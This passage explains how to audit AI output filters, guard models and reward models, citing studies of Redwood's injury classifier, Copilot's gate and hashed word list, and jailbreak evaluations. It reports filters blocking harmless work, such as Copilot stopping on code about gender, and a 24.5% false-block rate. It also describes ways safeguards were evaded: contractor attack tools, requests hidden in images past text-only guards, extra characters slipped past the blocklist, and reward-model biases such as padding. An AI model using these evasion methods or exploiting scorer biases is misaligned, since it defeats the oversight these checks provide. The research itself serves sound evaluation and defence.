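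They could set the threshold extremely low, and the final version blocked any sentence that the classifier gave more than a 0.18% probability of injury. In a test on 100,033 snippets, it missed 2 of the 2,447 injurious ones, a false acceptance rate of about 0.08%, and blocked 24.5% of the harmless ones. Yet readers who compared filtered and unfiltered continuations chose the filtered one 49.4% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss of quality. False blocks did little harm to quality here because a story can continue in many harmless ways and the system could try again.

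By these counts, about 1 in 37,000 of the snippets that passed the filter was injurious. This estimate is rough because it is based on only two failures, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 300,000.

The team then had contractors write injurious snippets that its classifier missed, first by hand and later with a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements that lowered the score. The team added these snippets and automatic paraphrases of them to the training data. After retraining, the average time needed to find a new failure rose from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it.

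On ordinary snippets, though, the classifier trained without attacks also missed 2 of 2,447. A test of this size couldn't have shown an improvement, since even a drop from two misses to none could easily be chance.

Four months after the paper, Daniel Ziegler (posting as dmz, 2022) wrote in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* that the project "fell well short" of its aim and that the tone of its first announcement had been too positive. In about 40 minutes with the tool, a colleague had written a scene in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier passed it, putting the probability of injury at 0.10%. The contractors' instructions had rewarded low scores and not severe injuries, so their examples were mostly borderline, such as an indirect hint at an earlier killing. The classifier had therefore seen few blatant failures like this one in training.

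dmz also suspected that much of the measured robustness came from the classifier learning to spot traces of the attack tool. Even after training, it gave more than 99% of a held-out set of tool-written snippets less than a 50% probability of injury, although people had labelled most snippets of this kind injurious. So doubling the time an attacker needs can be a real result and still say little about how the filter copes with a different attacker, or with no attacker at all.

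### Copilot's gate and its list of blocked words

GitHub Copilot suggests code as a programmer types. In 2022 it had a gate that determined whether to ask the language model for a suggestion. The gate was a logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum to a probability. By default, Copilot made no request if the probability was below 15%. The gate came with the software and ran on the programmer's computer, so outsiders could read its weights. *A Transformer-Based Approach for Smart Invocation of Automatic Code Completion* (de Moor, van Deursen and Izadi, 2024) lists the weights for the June 2022 version.

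The largest weight, apart from those for individual characters before the cursor, was 0.997, for a feature called the previous label, which recorded whether the programmer had accepted the last suggestion. An acceptance multiplied the odds of the next request by e^0.997, or about 2.7. If the gate gave a position in the code a probability of 10% after a rejection, too low for the programmer to get a suggestion, the same position would get 23% after an acceptance and pass.

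This creates a feedback loop. When the gate blocks a request, the programmer sees nothing to accept, so the label can't change. Waiting doesn't raise the score either, because it fell slightly as the time since the last label grew. A programmer who rejected one suggestion would get fewer chances to accept another until they reached a position that scored well for other reasons.

The programming language mattered about as much. The odds differed by a factor of about 2.7 between the languages with the highest and lowest weights. Markdown, a format for ordinary text, had the lowest weight, while C and Java had high weights. Someone writing documentation in Markdown might have concluded that the language model was of little use, when in many cases the software had not run the model.

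de Moor and colleagues built a similar gate from records of their own completion tool and found a trap in the training data. Automatic suggestions that programmers accepted were rare. When they trained the gate on the natural mix of cases, it correctly stopped 99.8% of the unwanted automatic suggestions, but it also stopped every single one that programmers would have accepted. After they rebalanced the data, it let through 66% of the wanted suggestions and stopped 65% of the unwanted ones. Overall accuracy would have favoured the first version, which was useless for automatic suggestions.

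They also cite a more complex filter, designed with Copilot's data, that could hide 53% of suggestions, at least 91% of which programmers would have rejected. But they report that programmers ignored about two-thirds of Copilot's suggestions anyway, which makes the 91% less impressive. If that rate applied here, about 33 of every 100 suggestions would be useful, and the filter could hide up to five of those, or one in seven.

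Copilot also had a much cruder filter, a list of blocked words. The list wasn't a learned scorer, but it could block the language model's output in the same way. The software stored each word only as a hash, a number calculated from its letters, so that nobody could simply read the list. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a computer scientist at New York University, worked out what the words were. According to NYU's *Banned*, the list had 1,170 words, and the software checked both the programmer's text and the model's suggestions against it. Besides slurs, it included "Israel", "Palestine", "communist", "liberal" and "socialist". Dolan-Gavitt thought some entries were there more to avoid embarrassment than to protect users.

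*JtR cracker for Copilot slur list hash format* (Dolan-Gavitt, 2021) shows why this was possible. The hash starts from a fixed number, and for each letter it multiplies by 33 and mixes in the letter's code, keeping only 32 bits. Anyone can hash millions of guesses and look for matches. There are about 4.3 billion possible hashes, so if they are evenly spread, a dictionary of 100,000 words would produce only about 0.03 accidental matches with the list. A match with a real word is therefore strong evidence that the word is on the list. But there are about 209 billion strings of eight lower-case letters, or nearly 50 for every hash, so a match with a meaningless string doesn't show that the string is on the list.

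Word lists of this kind also block harmless work. In *Copilot stops working on gender*, an archived discussion on GitHub, users complained that suggestions stopped when their code dealt with gender. One worked in fashion, where age and gender are ordinary categories for clothes. Another suggested getting round the problem by putting extra characters in front of the word. These accounts don't establish which component was responsible, but they show that such a block looks to users like a fault in the product.

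### What has changed since

The weighted sum from speech recognition is still used in the tilted distribution from soft best-of-n, where the log of a text's probability is ln p(y | x) + λr plus a constant. The base model provides the language-model score and the reward model provides the other term. Unlike the recogniser's language model, the base model is conditioned on the prompt. Setting λ too low gives the base model too much weight and produces a conventional answer to the question, whereas too much weight on the recogniser's language model could produce text unrelated to what the caller said.

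The empty translation poses little risk to a chat assistant that samples its answers, because sampling rarely produces a text with a probability of 1 in 10,000. The risk returns when developers add search or repeatedly distil from best-of-n, since either can expose defects that never appeared with a few candidates.

Redwood's favourable tradeoff between safety and quality depends on being able to sample another output when the filter blocks one. A false block rate of 24.5% would be unacceptable in a chat service that shows a refusal after every block, since the service would turn away about a quarter of harmless requests. Resampling also doesn't help if the filter blocks the only useful answer to a question. The filter's accuracy is also out of date. Its classifier had 304 million parameters, and Ziegler and colleagues expected larger ones to do much better, though they thought even these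 wouldn't solve the basic problem.

Outsiders now have less access to filters. Dolan-Gavitt could decode the word list, and others could read the gate's weights, because GitHub had put both on users' computers. When a filter runs on the provider's servers, outsiders see only prompts and outputs and must infer the filter's influence from them.

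## How can an auditor measure how much of the output is the scorer's doing?

An auditor with access to the provider's servers can rerun the system's choices without the scorer and compare the results. This requires a log of what the system could have shown as well as what it did show. For a sample of requests, the log should contain:

- the prompt and the conversation so far, with the versions of the base model and every scorer
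- the full text of every candidate, in the order the system drew them, including any that a filter rejected
- every score, with the threshold, the number of candidates and the rule for breaking ties
- the text the user finally saw, since a later component may have rewritten or replaced the winner.

The order of the candidates matters because the first one is a fair sample of what the base model writes for that prompt, even when a filter keeps drawing until something passes. In that case, a plain average over all the logged texts would give too much weight to the prompts whose candidates failed most often.

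### Replaying the choice

The auditor replays each logged request under several selection rules. With no scorer, the system shows the first candidate. With a random scorer, every candidate has the same chance of being shown, so the auditor can average over them. The auditor can also have another scorer rate the stored texts to see which ones it would have picked.

Suppose a software company's support assistant generates three candidate replies to each request and shows the one its reward model scores highest. The auditor adds scores from a second reward model and human quality ratings from 0 to 10, and notes whether each reply recommends the company's paid plan. All the figures are invented.

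| Request and candidate | Deployed scorer | Second scorer | Human rating | Recommends paid plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | 0.62 | **0.70** | 8 | no |
| 1B | **0.81** | 0.55 | 5 | yes |
| 1C | 0.40 | 0.30 | 4 | no |
| 2A | 0.55 | 0.60 | 6 | no |
| 2B | 0.52 | 0.45 | 5 | no |
| 2C | **0.77** | **0.80** | 9 | no |
| 3A | 0.35 | 0.35 | 7 | no |
| 3B | 0.30 | 0.20 | 3 | no |
| 3C | **0.45** | **0.50** | 5 | yes |
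| 4A | **0.90** | 0.65 | 7 | yes |
| 4B | 0.60 | **0.85** | 9 | no |
| 4C | 0.70 | 0.40 | 5 | no |

Replaying the four requests gives these results:

| Rule | Differs from deployed choice | Average rating | Recommends paid plan | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First candidate (no scorer) | 75% | 7.00 | 25% | 42% |
| Random, averaged | 67% | 6.08 | 25% | 0% |
| Deployed scorer | – | 6.50 | 75% | 19% |
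| Second scorer | 50% | 7.75 | 25% | 77% |
| Best-rated candidate | 75% | 8.25 | 0% | 100% |

The last column shows how much of the gap between a random choice and the best available candidate each rule closes. For the deployed scorer, this is (6.50 − 6.08) / (8.25 − 6.08), or 19%.

The clearest result is that the deployed scorer triples the share of answers that recommend the paid plan, from 25% to 75%. It picks such a candidate every time there is one. A random choice would do that once in 27 tries, so even this tiny log gives some evidence of a preference. The quality figures are much weaker evidence. The first candidates happened to do better than the deployed choices, but "first" and "random" both estimate how the system would do without a scorer, and the random average is steadier because it uses all twelve ratings.

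The share of outputs that the scorer changes is easy to misread, because any scorer that ignores the order of n different candidates will pick something other than the first one in (n − 1)/n of cases on average. At n = 16 that is about 94%, even if the scorer picks at random. Auditors should therefore count changes that matter to a user, such as a different conclusion or a new recommendation. Comparing two scorers is more informative, because they can pick the same candidate.

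If the company also blocks answers that score below 0.50, eight of the twelve candidates pass. Three in four requests get an answer that passes, and the third user gets the fallback even though people rated one of that user's candidates 7. A useful control for a filter is to block the same share of texts at random. If a trait becomes equally rare under the real filter and the random one, the real filter isn't targeting it.

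An auditor can also use a log with many candidates per request to work out how a smaller pool would have performed. *RGDT-Bench* (2026), a test of rule-based decisions, does this with groups of sixteen responses. If four of the sixteen are correct, then averaged over every possible set of four responses, a random choice is right 25% of the time and a perfect scorer 73%. Averaging over every set keeps the order of the candidates from affecting the result. In *Beyond Localization*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that the gain from a perfect choice levelled off quickly in pools of ten candidate software repairs. But they first put the repairs in the order that solved the most new problems soonest, which makes any such curve level off sooner.

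### How far from the best candidate?

People who check a scorer often report how well its scores correlate with human ratings across a whole data set, but a scorer can do well on this measure and still be poor at choosing between responses. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four responses to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots. The scores correlated moderately (0.47) with the reference ratings. Yet choosing the highest-scoring response closed only 21% of the gap between a random choice and the best response, and found the best response 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

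Most of the correlation came from differences between prompts. GPT-5's scores and the reference ratings tended to be lower on the same prompts, which doesn't help a reranker choose among responses to the same prompt. Within a prompt, the correlation was only 0.27. GPT-5 also used only about 20 different scores, so two-thirds of the pairs it scored were ties, which the system broke at random. Asking GPT-5 to compare two responses directly raised the share of the gap closed from 21% to 61% on a separate set of 7,000 pairs, though Landesberg notes that 500 very easy pairs inflated the results.

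A scorer can also find the best candidate less often than another selection method but lose less quality on average. In one test in *Reward Engine* (2026), a study of tool-using agents, a reward model found a best candidate in 183 of 312 cases, while a rule that always took the revised version found one in 206. But the reward model's choices fell short of the best by an average of 3.6 points, compared with 4.1 for the rule, because its mistakes were smaller.

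Rating errors can make the "best available candidate" look better than it is. If three candidates are equally good and the errors in their ratings have a standard deviation of one point, the highest rating will be about 0.85 points above the true quality on average. *How Much Can Best-of-N Help a World Action Model?* (2026) found a large effect of this kind in models that control robots. Picking the most successful of 16 candidate actions with hindsight seemed to raise the success rate by 10.2 percentage points. When the researchers used some trials to choose the action and a separate trial to measure it, the gain was 0.9 points, which could have been chance. Auditors can do the same with ratings by having one group of people pick the best candidate and another group rate it.

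### Two components that stop the same prompts

Credit is harder to assign when the base model can also refuse requests. Suppose a base model refuses 80 of 100 harmful prompts, and a guard model tested alone blocks 60 of the same 100. Together they stop 95. The guard adds 95 − 80 = 15 prompts, because the base model would have refused the other 45 that the guard blocks.

In a system's logs, the share of unsafe output that a guard appears to stop can depend on where the guard runs and what the log counts. If the guard checks prompts before the model receives them, the log shows 60 blocks by the guard and 35 refusals by the model, so the guard seems to account for 63% of the prompts stopped. If the guard gives the same verdicts after the model has responded, and the log counts only blocks of real answers, it shows 15 blocks and 80 refusals. The guard's apparent share falls to 16%, although users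 get the same protection.

Ablation means removing one component to see what changes. Removing only the guard lets 15 more prompts through, and replacing only the base model with one that never refuses lets 35 more through. Making both changes lets 95 more through, because that also releases 45 prompts that either component would stop on its own. An auditor who adds up the results of separate ablations will therefore underestimate what overlapping components do together.

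The Shapley value is one way to divide the whole 95 between the guard and the base model. *Compositional RL* (2026) defines it as the amount a component adds when it joins, averaged over every possible joining order. The guard adds 60 if it comes first and 15 if it comes second, for an average of 37.5. The base model adds 80 if it comes first and 35 if it comes second, for an average of 57.5. *Understanding and Optimizing Agentic Workflows via Shapley value* (2025) applies the same method to the planning, reasoning, action and reflection modules of language model agents. With k components, an exact calculation needs results for all 2^k combinations, so ten components need 1,024.

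The Shapley value is a reasonable way to divide credit, but it doesn't predict what will happen if the operator removes the guard. The relevant number for that decision is 15. If the operator plans to switch to a base model that refuses less, the guard's added share could rise to as much as 60, so the auditor would need to measure it again.

Guards also overlap with each other. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, tested guards against prompts designed to get around safety training. Llama Guard reduced the attacks' success rate by 67%, and WildGuard, another open guard model, reduced it by 71%. Using both reduced it by 84%, but if their mistakes were independent, the reduction would have been roughly 90%. Adding Llama Guard to a system that already has WildGuard therefore gains 13 points rather than the 67 it gains alone.

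### 0%, 45% or 99% of the refusals

In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) measured what share of a real system's refusals came from its guard. They put WildGuard, which accepts only text, in front of two open models that accept both text and images, InternVL3-8B and Pixtral-12B. Each test used 100 harmful prompts. When WildGuard blocked a prompt, the system returned a fixed sentence without running the model. The researchers counted blocks by searching for that exact sentence and used GPT-5 mini to identify refusals among the other responses. They then divided the number of blocks by the total number of refusals, including blocks, to get the guard's share.

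In some tests, they disguised the requests as code to complete or as formal logic. The table shows the results for Pixtral as counts out of 100 prompts, with the code disguise in the second and third rows.

| What the guard received | Guard blocks | Model refusals | Guard's share | Harmful answers without guard | Harmful answers with guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A placeholder, with the request in an image | 0 | 36 | 0% | 60 | 59 |
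| The disguised request | 28 | 35 | 44% | 60 | 44 |
| The original request behind the disguise | 98 | 1 | 99% | 60 | 1 |
| The plain request as text | 100 | 0 | 100% | 45 | 0 |

In the first row, the researchers wrote the harmful request in an image and sent only "Answer the question shown in the image" as text. WildGuard reads only text, so it never received the request. It blocked none of the 100 harmful images and none of 200 harmless ones, so its verdict did not depend on what the images contained. Llama Guard 3, also limited to text, went from 81 blocks to none in the same comparison. GuardReasoner-VL, which accepts images, blocked 98 and reduced Pixtral's harmful answers from 60 to 2.

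The second row shows what a deployed guard would face if an attacker disguised a request. Across both models and both disguises, the guard's share was 41–45%. The third row could not occur in deployment, because it gives the guard the request that the attacker has hidden. It can occur in an evaluation if the test software passes the guard the original prompt from the data set instead of the disguised version. A published table might describe both rows in the same way, even though the second leaves 44 harmful answers and the third leaves only 1.

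The guard's share of refusals does not measure its contribution to safety. In the second row, the guard blocked 28 prompts, but the guarded model gave only 16 fewer harmful answers than the unguarded one, so about 12 of the blocked prompts would have done no harm. Across the four combinations of model and disguise, the guard reduced harmful answers by 9 to 20 points, and three of the four reductions were statistically significant. When the guard received the original requests instead of the disguised ones, it reduced harmful answers by 38 to 59 points.

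The difference is clearer in the plain-text tests, where WildGuard produced 100% of the refusals for both models. This prevented 45 harmful answers from Pixtral but only five from InternVL3, which refused 96 of the 100 prompts without a guard. InternVL3's own refusals also hid WildGuard's failure on images. When the request was in an image, InternVL3's system gave seven harmful answers with WildGuard and eight without, so it looks safe unless the auditor counts how many requests WildGuard blocked.

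The same mistake, giving a defence the original request behind a disguised attack, can affect evaluations of other defences. ECSO, a method for models that accept images, describes the image in words, checks the first answer and may write a new one. In one test with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, ECSO appeared to reduce successful attacks by 63 points when it was given the original request, but with only the disguised request the reduction was three points and not significant. SemanticSmooth, which rewords the prompt several times and takes a majority vote, did equally well with or without the original request. It cut successful attacks from 57% to about 2% for the code disguise on InternVL3. Zhang and colleagues also examined four other released test programs and a widely used benchmark. They found no published result that the mistake had inflated, although several of these stored the original and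 disguised prompts in ways that made it easy to make.

The researchers thought of this analysis after collecting their data, so they registered predictions and tested them on 20 new combinations of model and test condition, where the predictions held. A second collection of the main data gave similar shares, but the exact percentages come from small tests of one guard and two open models. Refusal counts were also less stable than counts of harmful answers. A guard that blocks nothing should leave the model's refusals unchanged, yet InternVL3 refused 75 of the image requests with no guard and 91 with either text-only guard.

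A model can also decline and then partly comply, which makes the response both a refusal and harmful. This happened in 259 of 5,000 responses. Zhang and colleagues therefore sorted every response into five groups. The counts in the second row of the table are 28 for guard block, 21 for refusal only, 30 for harmful only, 14 for both, and 7 for neither.

### Four outcomes for every prompt

An auditor can keep a simpler record with four outcomes: the guard blocks the input, the model refuses, the guard blocks the output, or the user gets an answer. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (Cognetti and Krishnamachari, 2026) used this scheme to study Jev, a model that returns the probability that a statement or judgement is true. Jev scored prompts sent to Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model. The system blocked prompts that scored 0.9 or more and let through those below 0.3. For prompts in between, Qwen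 wrote an answer, and Jev then scored that answer alone.

The 970 prompts came from AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, and XSTest, which includes both unsafe prompts and safe ones that sound unsafe.

| Prompts | Input blocked | Model refused | Output blocked | Answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench (520) | 510 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| XSTest unsafe (200) | 151 | 7 | 5 | 37 |
| XSTest safe (250) | 1 | 3 | 6 | 240 |

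The table counts every prompt exactly once, and lists each stopped prompt only under the component that stopped it first. It therefore credits Qwen with 12 refusals of harmful prompts, although Qwen refused 193 without Jev. Jev blocked 668 harmful prompts, at the input or the output. Qwen would have refused 181 of these anyway. Jev's added share is the other 487, because Qwen answered 527 harmful prompts without Jev and 40 with it. Jev also blocked seven safe prompts, all of which Qwen would have answered, raising the number of unanswered safe prompts from three to ten.

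The researchers stored Qwen's response and Jev's score for every prompt, along with Jev's score for each of the 774 responses that weren't refusals. They could then replay each design exactly at any thresholds without running the system again, because Qwen always took the most probable token and Jev never changed the text. A system that samples, rewrites answers or holds a longer conversation would need new runs, since a different decision could change what the model writes next.

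Replay without the output check let through seven more harmful prompts and blocked six fewer safe ones. One of the researchers read the 13 responses that the check had blocked and found seven harmful and six safe. The input check had already stopped 661 of the 720 harmful prompts, so this result measures only what the output check adds to that input check. The output check would probably stop more if it were the only check.

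Replay also allowed a fairer comparison with a simpler design. With a single input threshold of 0.5, the system answered 17 harmful prompts and failed to answer 27 safe ones. The design with the output check answered 40 harmful prompts and failed to answer ten safe ones. But when the single threshold was raised to 0.765, the simpler design also failed to answer ten safe prompts, and it answered only 4.6% of the harmful ones, compared with 5.6% for the design with the output check. Tuning all three thresholds of the design with the output check lowered its rate to 3.9%, but that advantage may come from tuning on the same prompts used for testing. When the researchers tuned on 60% of the prompts and tested on the rest, the two designs tied.

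A response counted as "answered" is not always harmful. In a random sample of 40 harmful prompts that the unguarded model had answered, 34 responses were harmful and six were safe. The study detected refusals by searching for 14 phrases, so it counted a good answer about pineapples joining political parties as a refusal. Four-outcome accounting shows where the system stopped each prompt, but someone still has to read a sample of the texts.

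### Why users' reactions need an experiment

Replay can show which text another scorer would have picked, but not how users would have reacted to it. Missing reactions of this kind also skew a filter's training data. In the support example, the two scorers agree on requests 2 and 3, but users' reactions to those answers are weak evidence of how they would have reacted to the second scorer's choices on the other requests.

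Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*, showed how to use logs from an existing system to estimate how well a new rule would choose news articles at Yahoo. The method keeps only the logged cases where the new rule would have picked the article the user saw. The average reaction in those cases is an unbiased estimate for the new rule if the original system chose articles uniformly at random and the events are independent, conditions set out in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (2010). With 16 candidates, about one case in 16 counts, so 10,000 randomised requests provide only about 625 useful ones.

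Ordinary best-of-n breaks the first condition because it always shows the top candidate. A common correction gives more weight to texts that the system was unlikely to show, but it can't correct for texts that had no chance of being shown. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) finds that bias becomes the main problem with such logs, and collecting more of them doesn't remove it.

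A small randomised experiment can supply the missing evidence. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026) studies a related case in which users choose which model to use. It separates what a model would have written, which replay can recover, from how users would have judged it, which can be learned only by assigning some outputs at random. The paper proves that replay and a randomised experiment are enough together, and that a large ordinary log can only make the estimate more precise. The proof covers single exchanges, not conversations in which users adapt to earlier answers.

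### The JetBrains experiment

JetBrains ran live experiments of this kind on its code completion service and published the results in January 2026. Programmers saw 31% of the suggestions that the language model generated and accepted 31% of those, or about one in ten of all the suggestions generated. The share shown doesn't measure the filter alone, because a suggestion may no longer fit the code by the time it arrives.

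de Moor and colleagues assigned users to groups with and without the learned filter. The table shows the relative change that the filter produced.

| Language | Users (two groups) | Acceptance rate | Explicit cancellations per suggestion shown | Share of code written by completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java | 151 and 127 | +46.5% | −36.7% | −9.6% (not significant) |
| Python | 111 and 94 | +32.9% | −15.5% (not significant) | −14.0% (not significant) |
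| Kotlin | 95 and 62 | +47.6% | −35.0% (not significant) | −13.9% (not significant) |

A filter can raise the acceptance rate by showing fewer suggestions. Suppose programmers see 100 suggestions and accept 31 without the filter, but see 59 and accept 27 with it. The acceptance rate rises by 48%, but programmers lose four suggestions they would have used. The measured results fit this pattern. The estimated change in completed code was negative in all three languages. None of the falls was statistically significant, but the groups were small, so the experiment is only weak evidence that the filter doesn't reduce completed code. Some fixed rules, such as hiding code that would not compile, also applied to the filtered groups and probably made the learned filter look slightly better than it was.

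A separate experiment with about 3,500 Kotlin users tested the trigger, the classifier that decides whether to request a suggestion. The trigger raised the acceptance rate by 2.7% and reduced the share of code written by completion by 2.4%. Both groups kept the filter, so these figures measure the effect of adding the trigger to a system that already filters suggestions. The trigger's effect without the filter could be larger.

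In this test, generations per user fell by 13.8% instead of the intended 20%, probably because users adapted. If the trigger did stop 20% of requests, the number reaching it must have risen by about 8%, since 1.08 × 0.8 is roughly 0.86. Replaying old logs would have predicted the full 20%, because the requests in a log don't change when the trigger does. The experiment could detect the difference because it assigned whole users to each group and compared totals per user. If it had randomised individual requests, the same user would have had both versions, and the effect of one on later requests would have made the comparison less clear.

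The value of even a well-run live experiment depends on what it measures. Programmers tend to feel more productive when acceptance rates are higher, but de Moor and colleagues cite a study of AI tools from early 2025 in which experienced developers felt about 20% faster but were about 20% slower. In their own experiment, de Moor and colleagues did not measure how long programming tasks took.

A provider can responsibly randomise a safety filter only in the safer direction, by giving some users a slightly stricter threshold and comparing how often they and other users rephrase a question, complain or leave. This would measure how badly extra blocking affects ordinary users. Estimating how much harm the existing filter prevents would still require test prompts and reviews of blocked texts.

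## How can an auditor find out what a scorer rewards?

In the support example, the replay revealed the deployed scorer's preference for answers recommending the paid plan only because the auditor had thought to label that trait. Other methods can find preferences that nobody suspected, or measure how strongly a suspected one affects the score. Most of them only require the auditor to send texts to the scorer and read the numbers it returns.

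### Scoring every possible answer

An auditor can score every possible one-token answer to a question. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) did this with ten open reward models in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*. Nine came from the top twenty of a public leaderboard, and the tenth was the best-placed model with 2 billion parameters. The researchers used the same "greatest thing ever" question as in their later study of inherited values, and had each model score every token in its vocabulary as the answer. The vocabularies contained about 128,000 tokens for the Llama-based models and 256,000 for the Gemma-based ones, including word fragments, emoji and pieces of code.

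Two reward models from the same developer gave very different lists. The one based on Gemma gave its highest scores to forms of "love", "wonder" and "hope", along with "sonder", the realisation that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own. The one based on Llama scored "freedom" above "love". Later experiments traced this kind of difference to the pretrained models. The lowest-scoring entries were mostly violent crimes and slurs for the Gemma-based model and mostly fragments of code for the Llama-based one.

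Words for groups of people also scored very low. The Llama-based model gave "homosexuals" a lower score than every other token except one fragment of code. This alone doesn't prove bias, because no group's name is a sensible answer to the question. Christian and colleagues compared the reward models' rankings with human rankings from EloEverything, a website where visitors had made 1.8 million comparisons between about 7,500 things, people and concepts. "Black people" came about 203rd in the visitors' ranking and 6,591st in the models' average ranking. The visitors aren't a representative sample, but that alone is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 6,000 places. A cleaner test would compare the scores of names for similar groups, such as "homosexuals" and "heterosexuals".

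The researchers suspect that words for minorities often appear in the rejected responses of safety training data, which teaches reward models to score any mention of these groups low. They couldn't check this because developers rarely document the data. The explanation fits one result, though. A search for the lowest-scoring short strings found answers containing "Jews" for both the "greatest" question and a matching question about the worst thing ever. A reranker with this fault could remove both favourable and unfavourable mentions of a group from answers.

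The wording of the question also affected the scores. When it asked for the greatest or best thing, most of the reward models separated mildly positive words from strongly positive ones more sharply than they separated mildly negative words from strongly negative ones. When it asked for the worst thing, this pattern reversed on average, but in only five of the ten models. Many tokens scored low on both questions, and evasive answers such as "depends" and "impossible" scored high on both, so the two sets of scores weren't simply opposites. Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones. After the researchers allowed for how positive each word was, this effect was clear in eight models for the "worst" question but in only two for the "best" question.

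The reward models often ranked the same items differently. On the EloEverything items, two reward models put about 78% of item pairs in the same order on average (a Kendall correlation of 0.55). The average agreement with the human ranking was about 65% (a correlation of 0.29). Five reward models ranked "Unconditional love" first, but one ranked "Sports bra" first and another the book "Gödel, Escher, Bach". Replacing one well-regarded reward model with another may therefore change which outputs are selected.

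The method can't cover longer answers, since a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens already allows 16 billion two-token answers. For these, the researchers used a search that starts from a string and repeatedly swaps tokens to raise or lower the score. With the Gemma-based model, it found "LIFE" in capitals, with a full stop and the asterisks used for bold type. This string scored 9.4, while the best single tokens scored about 4.6. Under the preference formula, that gap means a preference of more than 99% for the longer string, so punctuation and formatting made far more difference than the choice between the top words. But a search can miss more extreme strings, and an extreme score affects users only if the base model writes something like that text.

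### Changing one thing at a time

A counterfactual pair is two texts that differ in one respect, such as bold type. If adding bold type raises an answer's score by 0.8, the preference formula predicts that the bold version would win 69% of comparisons with the plain one. Comparing the two scores measures the effect of bold type directly, but the auditor has to think of testing it first.

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, train a language model to suggest what to test. It works like this:

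1. The explainer reads a prompt and two responses, one of which the reward model scored higher, and proposes behaviours that might account for the difference.
2. Another language model adds each behaviour to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible.
3. The reward model scores the edited versions. A proposal passes if adding the behaviour raises the score and removing it lowers the score.
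4. The researchers train the explainer to favour proposals that passed over those that failed.

For the prompt "Why can cattle fly?", the higher-scoring response began by saying that they can't. Adding a denial to the start of the other response raised its score from 0.30 to 3.03. Moving the denial to the end of the higher-scoring response lowered its score from 7.06 to 5.75. Rewarding an early denial seems reasonable, so an auditor still has to judge which of the behaviours that pass such tests are faults.

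In tests on three reward models, with 300 new pairs for each, 38–48% of the trained explainers' proposals passed in both directions. The rate was 35–38% for GPT-4o without this training and 19–23% for an older method that picks from a fixed list of attributes. More than half of the best explainer's proposals failed in at least one direction, and some of the passes may be due to chance. If a pass needs only a move in the expected direction, an edit with a random effect would pass in both directions about a quarter of the time. An auditor should put irrelevant edits through the same test to measure how often this happens.

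The researchers also used 50 pairs of responses to look for faults in RM-Mistral-7B, an open reward model. After filtering and grouping the proposals, they listed six behaviours that could raise a score without improving the answer. The table illustrates each with a change to the sentence "You can expect around 70% accuracy."

| Behaviour | Example |
|---|---|
| Padding | Says the same thing again in other words |
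| Polished style | "You may anticipate an accuracy level of approximately 70%" |
| Repeating the user's context | Opens by restating the earlier accuracy of 68% |
| Broadening the scope | Adds that precision and recall are also worth considering |
| Assertive wording | Replaces "can expect" with "should expect" |
| Precise uncertainty | Adds a confidence level of 80–90% that nothing supports |

The list includes both assertive wording, which makes an answer sound more certain, and stated confidence levels, which indicate some doubt. A test that treats "confidence" as a single attribute might average the two and find no effect.

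He and colleagues then added these behaviours to rejected responses and retrained the reward model to keep rejecting them. The model's score on RewardHackBench, a test of resistance to such tricks, rose from 70.2 to 78.7. Retraining on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2, so the targeted examples account for only about 2.5 of the 8.5 points. This is some evidence that the six behaviours matter, though 50 pairs are too few to show how common each one is.

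It is hard to change only one thing when rewriting a response. Padding also makes an answer longer, and a language model adding a caveat may also smooth the prose. Auditors can reduce this problem by adding the behaviour in one rewrite, removing it from the result in a second, and comparing the two rewrites. The size of an effect also depends on the surrounding text. In another example, asking the user what kind of wave they meant raised a poor answer's score by 2.5 points, but removing the same question from a good answer lowered its score by only 0.3. The explainer compares two responses, so it can't find a fault that both share, such as flattery in every answer.

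### Letting the scorer choose

Translation researchers have used a different approach. They have the scorer choose among texts that a real system wrote, and the auditor checks the chosen texts for errors. Amrhein and Sennrich (2022) did this with COMET in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*. COMET is a neural network trained to predict human ratings of translations from the source sentence, the translation, and a human reference translation.

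A system choosing among its own candidates has no human reference. Minimum Bayes risk decoding uses the other candidates instead. The system samples translations h1 to h100 and gives each candidate h its average score against all of them:

score(h) = [u(h, h1) + u(h, h2) + … + u(h, h100)] / 100

Here u(h, h1) is the metric's score for h with h1 as the reference. The system then picks the candidate with the highest average score. The reasoning is that a translation close to most of the others is unlikely to contain a rare mistake. If nearly all the samples give a year as 1970, a sample that gives 1980 should get a lower average score.

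The translation metric COMET sometimes selected a translation with a wrong number. In one German sentence, a musician called Green left his band in 1970, but the translation COMET selected gave the year as 1980. An older metric, chrF++, which compares short strings of characters and words, selected a translation with the right year. The researchers ran the test on about 2,000 sentences translated between English and German, and checked every apparent number error by hand.

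| Metric used to choose | Numbers translated wrongly |
|---|---|
| BLEU (matching words and phrases) | 4.4% |
| chrF++ | 4.6% |
| COMET, 2020 version | 7.2% |
| COMET, 2021 version | 16.6% |

The newer version of COMET did much worse than the older one. The pattern was similar for names. In an earlier test, however, COMET mostly preferred a correct human translation to a copy with the numbers swapped, which suggests that it does penalise wrong numbers.

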